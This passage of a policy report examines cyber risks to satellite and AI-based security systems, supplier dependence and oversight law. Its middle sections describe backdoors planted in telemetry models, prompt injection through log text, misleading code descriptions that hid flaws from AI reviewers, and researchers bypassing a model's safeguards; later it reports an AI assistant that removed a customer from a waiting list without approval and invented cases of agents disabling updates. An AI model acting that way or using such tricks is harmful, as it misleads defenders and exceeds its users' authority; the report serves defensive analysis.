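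Colaluca said Viasat had not known that a large wind farm depended on the service, because independent distributors sold the service. An operator in that position can't estimate the damage a bad command would cause, even if someone reviews the command.

### Valid orders in implausible numbers

A modem can check whether a command comes from the right network and has the right format. The attackers' commands passed both checks. A Viasat official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the attackers had used "the normal function of the management plane", the part of the network that controls its equipment.

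The scale of the commands should have looked wrong, since an operator has no reason to wipe 40,000 customers' modems in one morning. If a control system allowed such commands to reach only 100 modems an hour without a second approval, an attacker would disable about 75 in 45 minutes. The operator would have to enforce the limit somewhere the attacker could not change it, such as in the modems or on a separate server.

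Colaluca conceded that better security hygiene could probably have prevented the less sophisticated part of the attack. Viasat later moved the service to newly built infrastructure.

### Three ways to mislead a system that interprets data

The KA-SAT attackers had to take over the management network before they could issue commands. A decision system, by contrast, generates its own commands from the data it receives. If an attacker can make a harmless satellite look hostile, or an intrusion look like a nightly backup, the system may respond as the attacker wants even though its software is intact and its passwords are secret.

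One way to mislead a decision system is to falsify its measurements. *PairWatch* (2026) describes an AI detector that estimates the probability that one satellite is deliberately staying close to another, for instance to spy on its signals. The detector uses the public orbit catalogue to calculate the distance between the two, how fast that distance is changing, their relative speed and the alignment of their orbits, every hour for 14 days. The design assumes that the adversary can't suppress the radar tracking behind the catalogue. That seems a fair assumption about a foreign satellite operator, but it would not hold against someone who had broken into the catalogue. Orbit data can also be wrong without any attack, as SpaceX's complaints about other operators showed.

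Deceiving a satellite's own sensors is harder. A sun sensor helps a satellite work out which way it is pointing by measuring the direction of sunlight. Researchers have fooled light sensors in demonstrations, but *Sun sensor calibration algorithms*, a 2025 survey, notes that doing so across long distances in space would take a laser that is still about as bright as sunlight when it reaches the sensor. The survey describes AI models as especially susceptible to such deception and suggests combining several sensors. *Silent Subversion* (2026) examines deception by implants that enter the satellite through its supply chain and so would not need to work from a distance.

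This evidence comes from research, not from attacks on satellites in service. Outside that research, false data has caused real problems even without AI. Counterfeit navigation signals have misled ships and aircraft, and in 1979 simulated missiles appeared on live warning screens by accident.

Attackers can also corrupt the examples from which a model learns. They may plant a backdoor this way, so that the model works normally until a particular pattern appears and then gives the answer they want. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025) describes a competition, part of a project funded by ESA, to find such patterns in models that forecast telemetry, the readings a satellite sends about its own condition. The organisers warn that adversaries could alter telemetry in transit or on the servers that store it. A second competition, *Fake or Real* (2025), asked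 participants to detect manipulated output from language models. Both were research exercises, and neither is evidence that anyone has planted a backdoor in an operating mission.

Ordinary testing is a poor defence against backdoors. If the pattern that triggers a backdoor occurs by chance in one of every million stretches of telemetry, a test on 10,000 stretches has only a 1% chance of including it. CrowdStrike's tests similarly passed because none of them used the broken field. Searching directly for suspicious patterns works better, but it also produces false alarms. An odd pattern may come from a new command sequence or mission phase, so an expert who knows the spacecraft still has to judge it.

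The remaining way applies to language models, which receive both their instructions and the material they are examining as text and may confuse the two. If a log or file contains words that look like an instruction, the model may follow them. This is called prompt injection. Outsiders can put such words in security logs because the logs record text they supply, such as the username in a failed login.

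A false statement can also mislead an AI model, even if it contains no instruction. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarises several experiments on AI models that review code for security flaws. After repeatedly refining the wording, Alexopoulos and colleagues used misleading descriptions attached to code changes to hide 32 of 33 real flaws from review systems of the kind companies use. Cruder wording sometimes made the models more suspicious. Thornton, by contrast, found that misleading comments in 100 code samples had no significant effect on the strongest models. These results all come from researchers' experiments, and the conflict between them suggests that the danger depends heavily on the model and on how persistently the attacker refines the wording.

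### Code auditors that trusted a false "safe"

An October 2026 study by Liu and Gao tested what happens when an AI model receives false information from another tool. They used 916 pairs of functions, which are short pieces of software, written in C or C++. One function in each pair had a known security flaw, and the other was the same function after its developers fixed it. Eleven model configurations from four Chinese companies carried out 16,572 audits, judging each function vulnerable or safe.

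Along with the code, the models usually received notes in the style of a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes were true. Others contained either a false assurance, such as a claim that line 12 checks a value when it does not, or a false alarm that a necessary check was missing. A model could detect either kind of false note by reading the function.

True notes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 75% of the flaws with true notes about the relevant code, but 64% with false assurances about the same code. Liu and Gao then tested seven more models, and false assurances lowered the scores of four of them by 13 to 19 points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy in any model. With deepseek-chat, they raised the share of fixed functions correctly judged safe from 67% to 79%, apparently because the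 alarm led the model to look for the check and find it.

The model's written answers support the same explanation. During audits, it disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. So it could usually recognise false assurances, but it often didn't check them during an audit.

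They tried several remedies, on different sets of functions:

| Remedy | Change in flaws found despite false assurances |
|---|---|
| Present assurances as claims to verify, first set | +18 points |
| The same wording, new functions | +8 points, not significant |
| Print the line of code that each note cites | No effect |
| Have the model judge the code before it sees the notes | +5 points |
| Check claims in a separate step and remove refuted ones | +6 points |
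| Check claims in a separate step and list refuted ones as false, final test | +12 points |

The wording that looked best at first probably did so by chance, a risk for anyone who adjusts a prompt until it works on a few examples. Listing the refuted claims did better in a final test on 300 new pairs, raising deepseek-chat's detection from 54% to 66% with no loss when the notes were true. A model from Alibaba gained half as much, which could have been chance. The method also doubles the number of calls to the model.

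Two of the eleven configurations seemed unaffected at first, mainly because they labeled nearly every function vulnerable regardless of the notes. One of them lost 11 points on a later set. The study doesn't cover the leading American models, and most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so stronger systems may be harder to mislead.

If the pattern carries over to alert triage, the main result will be wrongly closed alerts, the errors a SOC is least likely to notice. Security teams that connect several tools should therefore aim most of their checks at results that indicate no threat.

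### Why a second AI is not an independent check

The separate check used the same AI model as the audit. It worked because it compared the notes with the code, which nobody had falsified. If the code on the screen had also been false, a second reading would have confirmed the mistake.

Suppose two models each misclassify 5% of alerts, independently. Both will be wrong about only one alert in 400, and a team that measured this rate over several months without an attack might feel safe letting the models close alerts when they agree. Then an intruder deletes the record of a login. Neither model receives any evidence of the login, so both classify the account as safe. The team measured the one-in-400 rate on genuine logs, so that rate doesn't apply when an attacker alters them.

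A second model can still help catch reasoning errors. In AIDA, the triage system that missed 3% of attack alerts, one agent checks for gaps in the evidence that another has collected. It can detect that a search covered the wrong hour, but if every search uses the same altered log, it has no more reliable source to check the results against.

An independent check needs evidence that the attacker would have to falsify separately, such as a copy of the logs on a machine the attacker can't reach, or data from a second type of sensor, as in missile warning. For a satellite, the check might be a phone call to the other operator.

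Adding sources creates another problem, because an attacker can exploit disagreement between them. An attacker who falsifies one of two sources can stop a system that requires both to agree, or trigger one that acts on either. The safer rule depends on the action. One source can be enough for a protective step such as closing a camera's shutter, but jamming another country's satellite should require both sources to agree and a person to review them.

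### A warning from Estonia

Researchers at CR14, a cybersecurity training and research centre in Estonia, have warned that AI could lead an attack that causes havoc in orbit in as little as two years. Pultarova reports their reasoning in *An AI cyberattack could trigger a satellite apocalypse*, which Space.com had published by March 2026. Kristjan Keskküla, who runs the centre's space exercises, said that AI agents can now make decisions and devise new ways to exploit weaknesses, while many older satellites have no protection against hackers. He fears attackers could take over a satellite and steer it into another, creating thousands of fragments.

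In the same article, Clémence Poirier, a researcher at ETH Zurich, said that no AI-enabled cyberattack on space systems was known. As an example of preparation, she cited a 2024 disclosure by OpenAI and Microsoft that the Russian group Fancy Bear had used language models to research satellite communications and radar. Andrzej Olchawa, an engineer at the company VisionSpace, said that understanding a spacecraft's commands once meant studying thousands of technical pages, and that a language model now does much of this work.

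The steps in the forecast are not equally likely. Breaking into an operator's ground network has become much more plausible since the article appeared, given GPT-6.2 Astra's results on the simulated company network and the autumn's rise in attacks that use AI agents. Neither involved satellites, but the KA-SAT attack showed that an intruder can disable a space service from an ordinary computer network on the ground.

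Steering one satellite into another is far harder. Under the collision formula used for Starlink, even a perfectly aimed satellite would hit its target on only about one pass in 800, assuming a combined radius of 10 m and an uncertainty of 200 m in each direction. With an uncertainty of 50 m, the chance rises to about one in 50. The target might also move, and the hijacked satellite's owner would have time to notice and warn others. Some danger remains because an attacker could keep trying, and debris or a dead satellite can't dodge.

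An attack that copied KA-SAT on a larger scale seems more plausible within two years. A single destructive command sent to a whole constellation would need no aiming, and it could leave thousands of satellites unable to avoid colliding with each other or with other objects. CR14's business is training people for such events, and its researchers gave no probability, so the two-year timeframe deserves less weight than the mechanism. But specialists have been surprised before. Kristina Walter of the US National Security Agency said the agency had expected attacks on defence contractors before the invasion of Ukraine, but not one on a satellite internet provider.

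Poirier's statement is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because the victim of an attack sees logins and commands, which look much the same whether a person or an AI agent sent them. After more than a year, Viasat still could not explain the first successful login, even with help from outside investigators and the National Security Agency.

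## Who controls the data, satellites and models a state depends on

A supplier can cut off its own customers within minutes, without first breaking into a network as the KA-SAT attackers had to. The customers may be unable to tell whether the supplier chose to cut them off or a fault or an attack was responsible. This dependence limits a state's sovereignty, meaning its ability to keep seeing, deciding and acting without another state's or company's permission. The disputes over satellites and tracking data did not involve AI. The disputes over AI mostly concern models that find flaws in software, and they became acute in 2026.

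### Four kinds of dependence

A state may depend on someone else's sensors and orbit catalogue, satellites, AI model or cloud, or choice of thresholds and defaults.

| Dependence | Supplier can withhold | Supplier can alter | Supplier can see | Would the user notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and orbit catalogue | Collision warnings | Positions, uncertainties, which objects are listed | The user's planned manoeuvres, if it shares them | A full stop, yes; one missing object, probably not |
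| Satellites | Coverage or images, by area or customer | Speed, resolution, delay | Where terminals are, which places the user photographs | An outage, yes; its cause, often not |
| AI model or cloud | The service, or its newest version | The model's behaviour, through training or filters | The questions, code and logs the user sends | A refusal, yes; a slightly worse answer, rarely |
| Thresholds and defaults | Alerts below the line | The line itself | Nothing more | Only if the supplier publishes them or the user tests for them |

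Small changes are the hardest to notice. If a supplier removes one satellite from its catalogue, the user receives no messages about it, just as when the satellite is far away. If a new filter makes an AI model slightly worse at reading some kinds of code, its answers still look much like they did before. A user needs a second source or regular tests with known answers to find such changes.

A supplier's thresholds are easy to overlook as a form of control because the supplier doesn't have to single out any customer. A state that waits for American emergency notifications accepts the American threshold for an emergency, which the United States relied on when it rejected China's complaint about Starlink.

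### Starlink over Kherson and Crimea

Ukraine began using Starlink early in the war and had received more than 50,000 terminals by April 2025. The Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025) carries a Reuters investigation into a shutdown around 30 September 2022, when Ukrainian troops were advancing in the Kherson region. Three people familiar with the order said Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, told a senior engineer to cut coverage there and in other areas Russia had seized. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals.

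Drones watching Russian forces lost their connection, and artillery units that relied on Starlink to aim struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces blamed the outage for a failed attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav, a town Ukraine later took.

SpaceX called the report inaccurate but didn't say what was wrong with it. A few months earlier, Musk had written that the company would never do such a thing. The outage is better established than the order, because people near the front experienced it. Reuters could not find out how long it lasted or what prompted it. The three sources believed Musk feared Russian nuclear retaliation, a worry some senior US officials shared.

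During the outage, Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon and got few explanations. Users didn't know whether the cause was a technical fault, sabotage or something else. The right response depends on the cause. An army can repair a fault or defend against sabotage, but if the supplier has cut off the service, it has to negotiate.

Crimea is a separate case, in which Ukraine was probably limited by Starlink's default coverage rather than by a shutdown. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote that Musk had coverage there disabled in September 2022 to prevent a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that Starlink had never covered Crimea and that he had refused a request to extend it. Isaacson conceded that his account was flawed. In both versions Ukraine could not use Starlink for the attack, but in Musk's version the service did not change, so no one could have noticed a shutdown.

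SpaceX also said in 2023 that it had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink for some purposes, including drone attacks. It gave no details, so Ukrainian units could learn the exact limits only when a use was blocked.

### A week without American satellite images

In early March 2025, the Trump administration stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine to press it into peace talks. It also cut off Ukraine's access to images from the American company Maxar, which Ukraine received through a US government programme, Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery (GEGD). DW's *US company Maxar blocks Ukrainian access to satellite imagery* (2025) reports that Maxar confirmed the loss of access on 7 March.

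In a statement quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Maxar confirms US government blocked Ukrainian access to satellite data* (2025), Maxar said that the US government, not the company, had suspended Ukrainian users' accounts. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told the Associated Press that the decision reflected the administration's directive on support to Ukraine, according to Value the Markets' *Russia attacks Ukraine's energy supplies as US cuts its access*. *Maxar restores access to commercial satellite imagery for Ukraine* (Haftko, 2025) reports that users had access again by 12 March, so the suspension lasted about a week at most.

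Ukrainian users noticed at once. The first explanation they received was a notice that an "administrative request" had blocked their accounts, with instructions to reset their passwords. Resetting them would not have reversed the decision, which was made in Washington.

The images had helped Ukraine target strategic sites in Russia and positions near the front, according to a Ukrainian government page, *Maxar restores Ukrainian users' access to GEGD satellite images* (2025). The harm from losing them is hard to isolate because Ukraine lost other American intelligence at the same time. The Associated Press wrote that the loss of US intelligence as a whole significantly weakened Ukraine's ability to strike inside Russia and defend itself.

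### Who keeps the orbit catalogue

An interruption to the American orbit catalogue would affect many countries. The US military provides free collision warnings through its Space-Track website, and operators around the world, including ESA, rely on them. Even SpaceX has blamed a Space-Track outage for some of its failed avoidance manoeuvres.

The public American catalogue is also incomplete. In 2007, French officials said that their GRAVES radar had found 20 to 30 satellites the catalogue omitted, although it listed French military satellites. They planned to use the discovery to press the United States to stop publishing the French satellites' orbits. With its own radar, France could check the American catalogue and had something to bargain with.

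The United States has been building a civil successor, the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS), so that the military can concentrate on threats. The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Data and Information Policy and User Agreement* (2025) provides for sharing data openly with operators, researchers and the public, as far as the US government judges that national security and the law allow.

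The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS User Agreement and Data Use Terms* (2025) gives users a perpetual licence to use the collision warnings they receive for spaceflight safety. A warning is useful for only a few days, so the right to keep using old warnings is worth much less than a right to receive new ones. The office can also change the agreement by publishing a new version, which both companies and national governments must accept to keep using the system.

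The Trump administration sought to end TraCSS in its 2026 budget request, arguing that private companies could do the job, according to Breaking Defense's *SpaceX unveils ‘Stargaze’ space tracking system*. In August 2026, SatNews described the move from military tracking to TraCSS as still under way.

The European Union has offered its own collision warnings since 2016 through EU Space Surveillance and Tracking (EU SST), which now combines radars, telescopes and lasers from 15 member states. This gives European operators another source of warnings if Space-Track fails. But EU SST also uses American data, and its warnings would be less complete without it. Some national sensors serve more than one country. Chatham House notes that the British radar at Fylingdales provides missile warning and space surveillance to both Britain and the United States.

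### What operators give SpaceX for Stargaze

Stargaze, which tracks objects with the cameras on Starlink satellites, is a possible alternative to government tracking. SpaceX opened it to outside operators on 25 August 2026. The service is free, but SatNews reports that operators must submit their ephemerides, including precise positions and planned manoeuvres. Only satellite operators can use the programming interface, and they must contact SpaceX to sign up, according to Starlink's *Space Safety Platform Documentation*.

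Jalopnik's *SpaceX Comes Up With Yet Another New Business Model* compares SpaceX's collision-avoidance service to a social media platform, where users give up their data in exchange for the service. The comparison is partly fair. Collision avoidance works only if operators share their paths, and SpaceX publishes those of its own satellites. But SpaceX also competes with many of the operators it serves, and it could learn from their plans which satellites are about to move or are having trouble. The terms also suit military and intelligence operators badly, because many of these users, for whom dependence matters most, won't share their paths.

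Stargaze can't replace the public catalogue. A US government expert told Breaking Defense that Stargaze covers only the lower part of low Earth orbit because "their star trackers aren't telescopes". So it would not help a state protect communications satellites in geostationary orbit, 36,000 km up.

Within its range, Stargaze may be the best source available. ISS Tracker's *Stargazing into the future of SSA* quotes an engineer at Amazon Leo, a rival satellite network, who said it would be a game changer if SpaceX's figures were true. The article also warns that Stargaze could threaten other tracking companies. If a free service drives paid ones out of business, operators will have fewer sources to check its data against.

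Richard DalBello, who used to run the office responsible for TraCSS, welcomed Stargaze but argued that collision avoidance still needs a neutral public system that doesn't depend on one operator's incentives or terms. He was defending his old programme, but SpaceX does have a conflict of interest. When a Starlink satellite and a competitor's satellite approach each other, SpaceX would both supply the warning and be a party to any dispute about who should move.

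### Who could use Mythos in 2026

In April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave access only to selected organisations. Defenders wanted it so they could fix the flaws before attackers found them. Four sources cover the main changes in access: The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

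| Date in 2026 | Who had access |
|---|---|
| April | 12 US technology companies and about 40 other organisations get Mythos Preview; Britain's AI Security Institute tests it |
| Early June | About 200 organisations, including Canada's cybersecurity agency |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5; a few partners get Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards |
| 12 June | Nobody can use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
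| 26 June | Some US organisations regain Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| September | The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gets Mythos 5, but not the newer Mythos 5.1 |

At first Anthropic decided who got the model. In April, Politico asked officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it was even in talks with the company. The Decoder quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who found it deeply concerning that companies rather than regulators were making these decisions.

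On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by the company. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern.

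The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check the claim.

Some organisations kept access to the older Mythos Preview, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). ENISA had been invited to join but learned that it no longer could, and Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that the criteria for access were unknown. In the United States, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes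 limits*).

The US government lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on release procedures and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department reserved the right to bring the controls back, as TechCentral's *Washington backs down on Anthropic AI export curbs* reports.

Fable 5 also came back with a new filter, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Users are told when a request is blocked, and the request then goes to an older model. Suppliers should make such changes visible in this way so that users can adjust, because a silent switch to a weaker model would be much harder to detect.

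### How allied governments responded

Allied governments complained about their dependence while asking for more access. France's research minister, Philippe Baptiste, warned of a "kill switch", according to IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026). Australia's signals intelligence agency had received Mythos Preview about two weeks before the order. It responded that it remained committed to working with the United States, in a statement quoted in Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI*. Australian agencies did not get Mythos back when Fable returned. Canada's draft AI strategy reportedly included plans for an alliance of countries to develop AI capabilities together.

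The EU negotiated for more than three months before ENISA got access to Mythos, and the agency received an older version. Britain's institute, which had tested the first Mythos, did not get the newest version either. A state can therefore fall behind if it misses an update, even if its access is never cut off.

OpenAI offered an alternative. Its *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists ENISA, NATO and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among the users of its cybersecurity models, and says Ukraine's digital ministry uses its tools to protect civilian infrastructure. These customers now depend less on Anthropic's decisions, but they still depend just as much on those of the US government. In June, the government had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did so. In November, OpenAI released the stronger GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted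 customers first, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

OpenAI reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a month. A supplier that handles so much of a customer's text could learn a great deal about the customer's weaknesses unless contracts and technical controls prevent it.

### Disputes inside the United States

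A state can also depend on a company in its own country. In February 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in defence work.

On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's holding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it from doing work the military considered authorised. The dissenting judge argued that a contractor's honest and open enforcement of its restrictions was not the kind of risk the law covers. In a separate case in August, a federal judge in California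 had ruled against the government, finding no real basis to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a repost of an ABC News report, describes both opinions.

The rulings rest on different legal grounds, and the reports mention no finding that Anthropic had secretly altered a model. The dispute involves two risks that are easy to confuse: announced restrictions and hidden changes. The military can plan around a restriction that the supplier has announced, or buy a different model. A hidden change is more dangerous because the user may discover it only during an operation. The Pentagon had the power to punish Anthropic, an American company, but still lost the tool and had to replace it.

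SpaceX gives the United States a similar problem. During a quarrel with President Trump in 2025, Musk threatened to decommission the spacecraft that carries American astronauts. He withdrew the threat, but NASA's lawyers had already felt they had to consider whether it counted as notice that SpaceX was ending its contract. Reuters put SpaceX's federal contracts at about $22 billion.

### What it costs to depend less

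Building national systems gives a state the most control, but it is expensive. Britain's 2021 space strategy committed £5 billion over ten years to military satellite communications and £1.4 billion to new technologies. According to Chatham House, NATO would need more than 50 satellites working at all times to operate independently on land, at sea and in the air, while commercial companies provide more than 70% of the satellite communications used for defence. To share some of the burden, eighteen NATO members are combining national satellites into a common surveillance network instead of building one that NATO would own.

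Buying from several suppliers costs less. *Space Force Picks Six Companies for Commercial Reserve Fleet* (Albon, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the US Space Force chose six companies, including one Australian and one Canadian, to provide extra tracking when it needs it. The pilot had cost $1.1 million for four companies over 90 days. Having several suppliers protects a state if one company fails or changes its mind, but not against a government that controls them all. A European agency with contracts at three American AI companies would still have a single point of failure, the US government.

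Open-weight models, which users can download and run on their own computers, avoid that problem because nobody can take them back. They are already good enough for some work. In the triage test described earlier, the small Qwen3.5 9B did as well as GPT-4.1, and in Anthropic's own tests, Kimi K2.7, another open-weight model, could find the flaws in the Amazon report.

The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading American ones. A state that uses them depends on how the developer trained them and has to look for backdoors itself. It also needs its own hardware and staff, and nobody else will warn it if someone misuses the model. Attackers can use these models too, with the safeguards removed. Some security researchers therefore complain that OpenAI puts defenders at a disadvantage by restricting what they can do with its models, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI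 opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

Contracts mainly protect a buyer against a supplier's own decisions. A buyer can ask for advance notice of changes, a true explanation of any outage, the right to keep using a tested version, and limits on what the supplier stores. Lori Garver, a former deputy head of NASA, wants contractual assurances that Musk won't cut off services to the US government. Such terms can raise the price, and a small customer may not get them. They offer little protection against an export order, which a supplier has to obey whatever it has promised.

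A manual fallback works against any cut-off, provided people practise it. Suppose an AI agent that sorts 1,000 security alerts a day becomes unavailable. Five analysts who spend ten minutes on each alert can check 240 in an eight-hour day. Over 18 days, roughly the length of the June suspension, about 13,700 alerts would go unread, so the team has to decide beforehand which alerts to check first. Analysts can practise by working for a day without seeing the agent's results while the agent keeps running. This takes staff time but leaves no gap in protection.

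Switching to another model takes preparation too. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to list every direct and indirect use of a model. It also warns that a replacement may need its own review before use.

### When the foreign system is safer

A national system can leave a state less secure if it is much weaker than the foreign one it replaces. OpenAI's account of its European customers gives some evidence for this. Poland's cybersecurity team used the company's models to help find six flaws in widely used network equipment, and the manufacturer fixed them. ENISA and the EU institutions' own cybersecurity team reviewed 27 software projects with several leading models, including OpenAI's. Of the 88 possible flaws that the software's maintainers assessed, 95% were real. OpenAI chose these examples to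 promote its products, and they include no comparison with a European model. Still, a state that gave up such tools would probably find fewer flaws.

Poor position data from weaker tracking can lower the calculated probability of a collision. A state that switched from good foreign data to its own poor data could therefore get fewer alarms and mistakenly think it was safer.

The choice depends on when the foreign system is likely to be unavailable. Suppose it catches 97% of attacks while it works, a national system catches 60%, and analysts without either catch 20%. If a share f of all attacks comes while the foreign system is cut off, the foreign system is better as long as

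0.97(1 − f) + 0.20f > 0.60,

which means f < 48%.

An 18-day suspension covers about 5% of a year. If attacks are spread evenly over the year, a state that relies on the foreign system will still catch about 93% of them. But suspensions and attacks may not be independent. Ukraine lost access to satellite images in the middle of a war, and an enemy that learns of a suspension can attack while it lasts. If all the attacks that matter come during the suspension, the state catches only 20% of them, instead of the 97% it would catch with the foreign system.

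A state can use the foreign system every day and keep the national one ready for a cut-off. With the same figures, it catches 97% of attacks in normal times and 60% during a cut-off. It has to pay for both systems, and its staff have to use the national one often enough to know how to run it. A state that can't afford this for everything should start with the functions it would need on the first day of a crisis, such as communications with its own forces.

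## What the rules on human oversight require, and what they leave out

A state or company that fully controls its software still has to decide which of the software's actions need a person's approval. Few binding rules help with that decision. The most complete advice comes from six national cyber agencies and is voluntary. The EU's AI Act sets detailed requirements for human oversight, but it excludes military systems and probably doesn't cover most software for cyber defence or satellite operations. Space law makes governments responsible for private satellites but doesn't settle whether a person must approve a manoeuvre.

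### Six agencies' advice on AI agents

Six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States jointly wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). When it came out on 1 May, CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, urged organisations not to give agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. The guidance sorts the risks into five categories and illustrates them with invented cases:

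| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Privilege | A purchasing agent can use the finance, email and contract systems, so an intruder who takes over one minor tool connected to it can approve payments |
| Design and configuration | An agent checks permissions only at start-up, and an intruder keeps using the old ones |
| Behaviour | An agent told to keep a system running disables security updates to avoid restarts |
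| Structural | One agent makes up a result, other agents accept it, and the failure spreads |
| Accountability | Several agents share a decision, and the logs don't show which of them caused the error |

The agencies want people, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. They say a person should approve any high-impact action, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records, before an agent carries it out. For moderate stakes, they accept the agreement of several agents, which is a weak check if all the agents read the same falsified log. For high stakes, they want a person's approval as well as the agents' agreement.

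They also ask organisations to classify each action by its likely impact and by how easily someone could reverse it. Reversibility needs checking in advance because an agent may have permission to delete something but not to restore it. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant in Australia that had booked gym classes for its user. To get a place, the assistant removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval, and it could not undo the removal.

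The guidance's strictest rule is that agents should be used only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This is better read as advice for a technology that the agencies consider immature, since they tie it to the present state of security practices, testing and standards. Taken literally, it would rule out most automatic containment, because disconnecting a server is rarely low-risk. Yet the same document gives detailed rules for high-impact actions, and in July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published further advice on agents in cyber defence, including logging their actions and keeping a way to halt them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, another co-author, is planning a national system whose agents respond to attacks in real time.

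The agencies' recommendation that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default fits cyber defence badly. An agent that stops halfway through containing an intrusion leaves the intruder free to continue, whereas an agent that pays invoices can stop safely because the payment can wait until morning.

The document's recommendations are not binding, and its disclaimer describes the material as general and not legal advice. The recommendations may still have some legal effect, because a court or insurer deciding whether an organisation took reasonable care could compare its conduct with what the cyber agencies of five countries had advised.

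### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is binding law. It puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems, a legal category defined by lists of products and uses. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to the task must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
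- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These conditions resemble those needed for a real human check, but Article 14 sets no minimum time for a decision and doesn't require a second source of information.

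Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires people to approve each output only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a watch list. Two people normally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. For other uses, a person who watches the system and can stop it may be enough, depending on the risk.

Article 14 is unusual for a law in mentioning automation bias, but the provider only has to enable overseers to remain aware of it, and a warning in the manual might count towards that. In the experiments with planted errors, people accepted a good deal of bad advice even though they could reject it. Article 14 itself does not require anyone to measure how often overseers catch mistakes.

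### Why the AI Act misses most of these systems

The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a government or a company. If an air force and a civilian satellite operator use the same tool, the exclusion covers only the air force's use.

It also applies only to AI, which it defines as a system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, distinguishes AI from software that only carries out rules written by people. Tricco, Almenar and colleagues describe SpaceX's collision avoidance as AI in *The protection of AI-based space systems from a data-driven governance perspective*. But the process that NASA and SpaceX engineers have published uses a fixed threshold, so it probably isn't AI under this definition.

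A system that counts as AI must also fall into a high-risk category for the oversight rules to apply. The closest category covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Another recital excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. Recitals guide how courts read a law but aren't rules, so a court could in theory take a different view.

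The results for typical systems are as follows:

| System | High-risk under the AI Act? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that sorts security alerts | Almost certainly not | Used solely for cybersecurity |
| Agent that disconnects hospital servers | Almost certainly not | Same reason, and hospitals aren't in the infrastructure category |
| Satellite software with a fixed collision threshold | Probably not | Follows rules that people wrote |
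| Machine-learning model that moves an Earth-observation satellite | Probably not | Space is not on the list |
| Machine-learning model that moves a broadband satellite | Arguable | Could protect critical digital infrastructure |
| Military planning or missile-warning tool | No | Military use |

The broadband satellite is an arguable case that no court has settled. Critical digital infrastructure includes public communications networks, and software that prevents a collision protects part of the network from physical damage.

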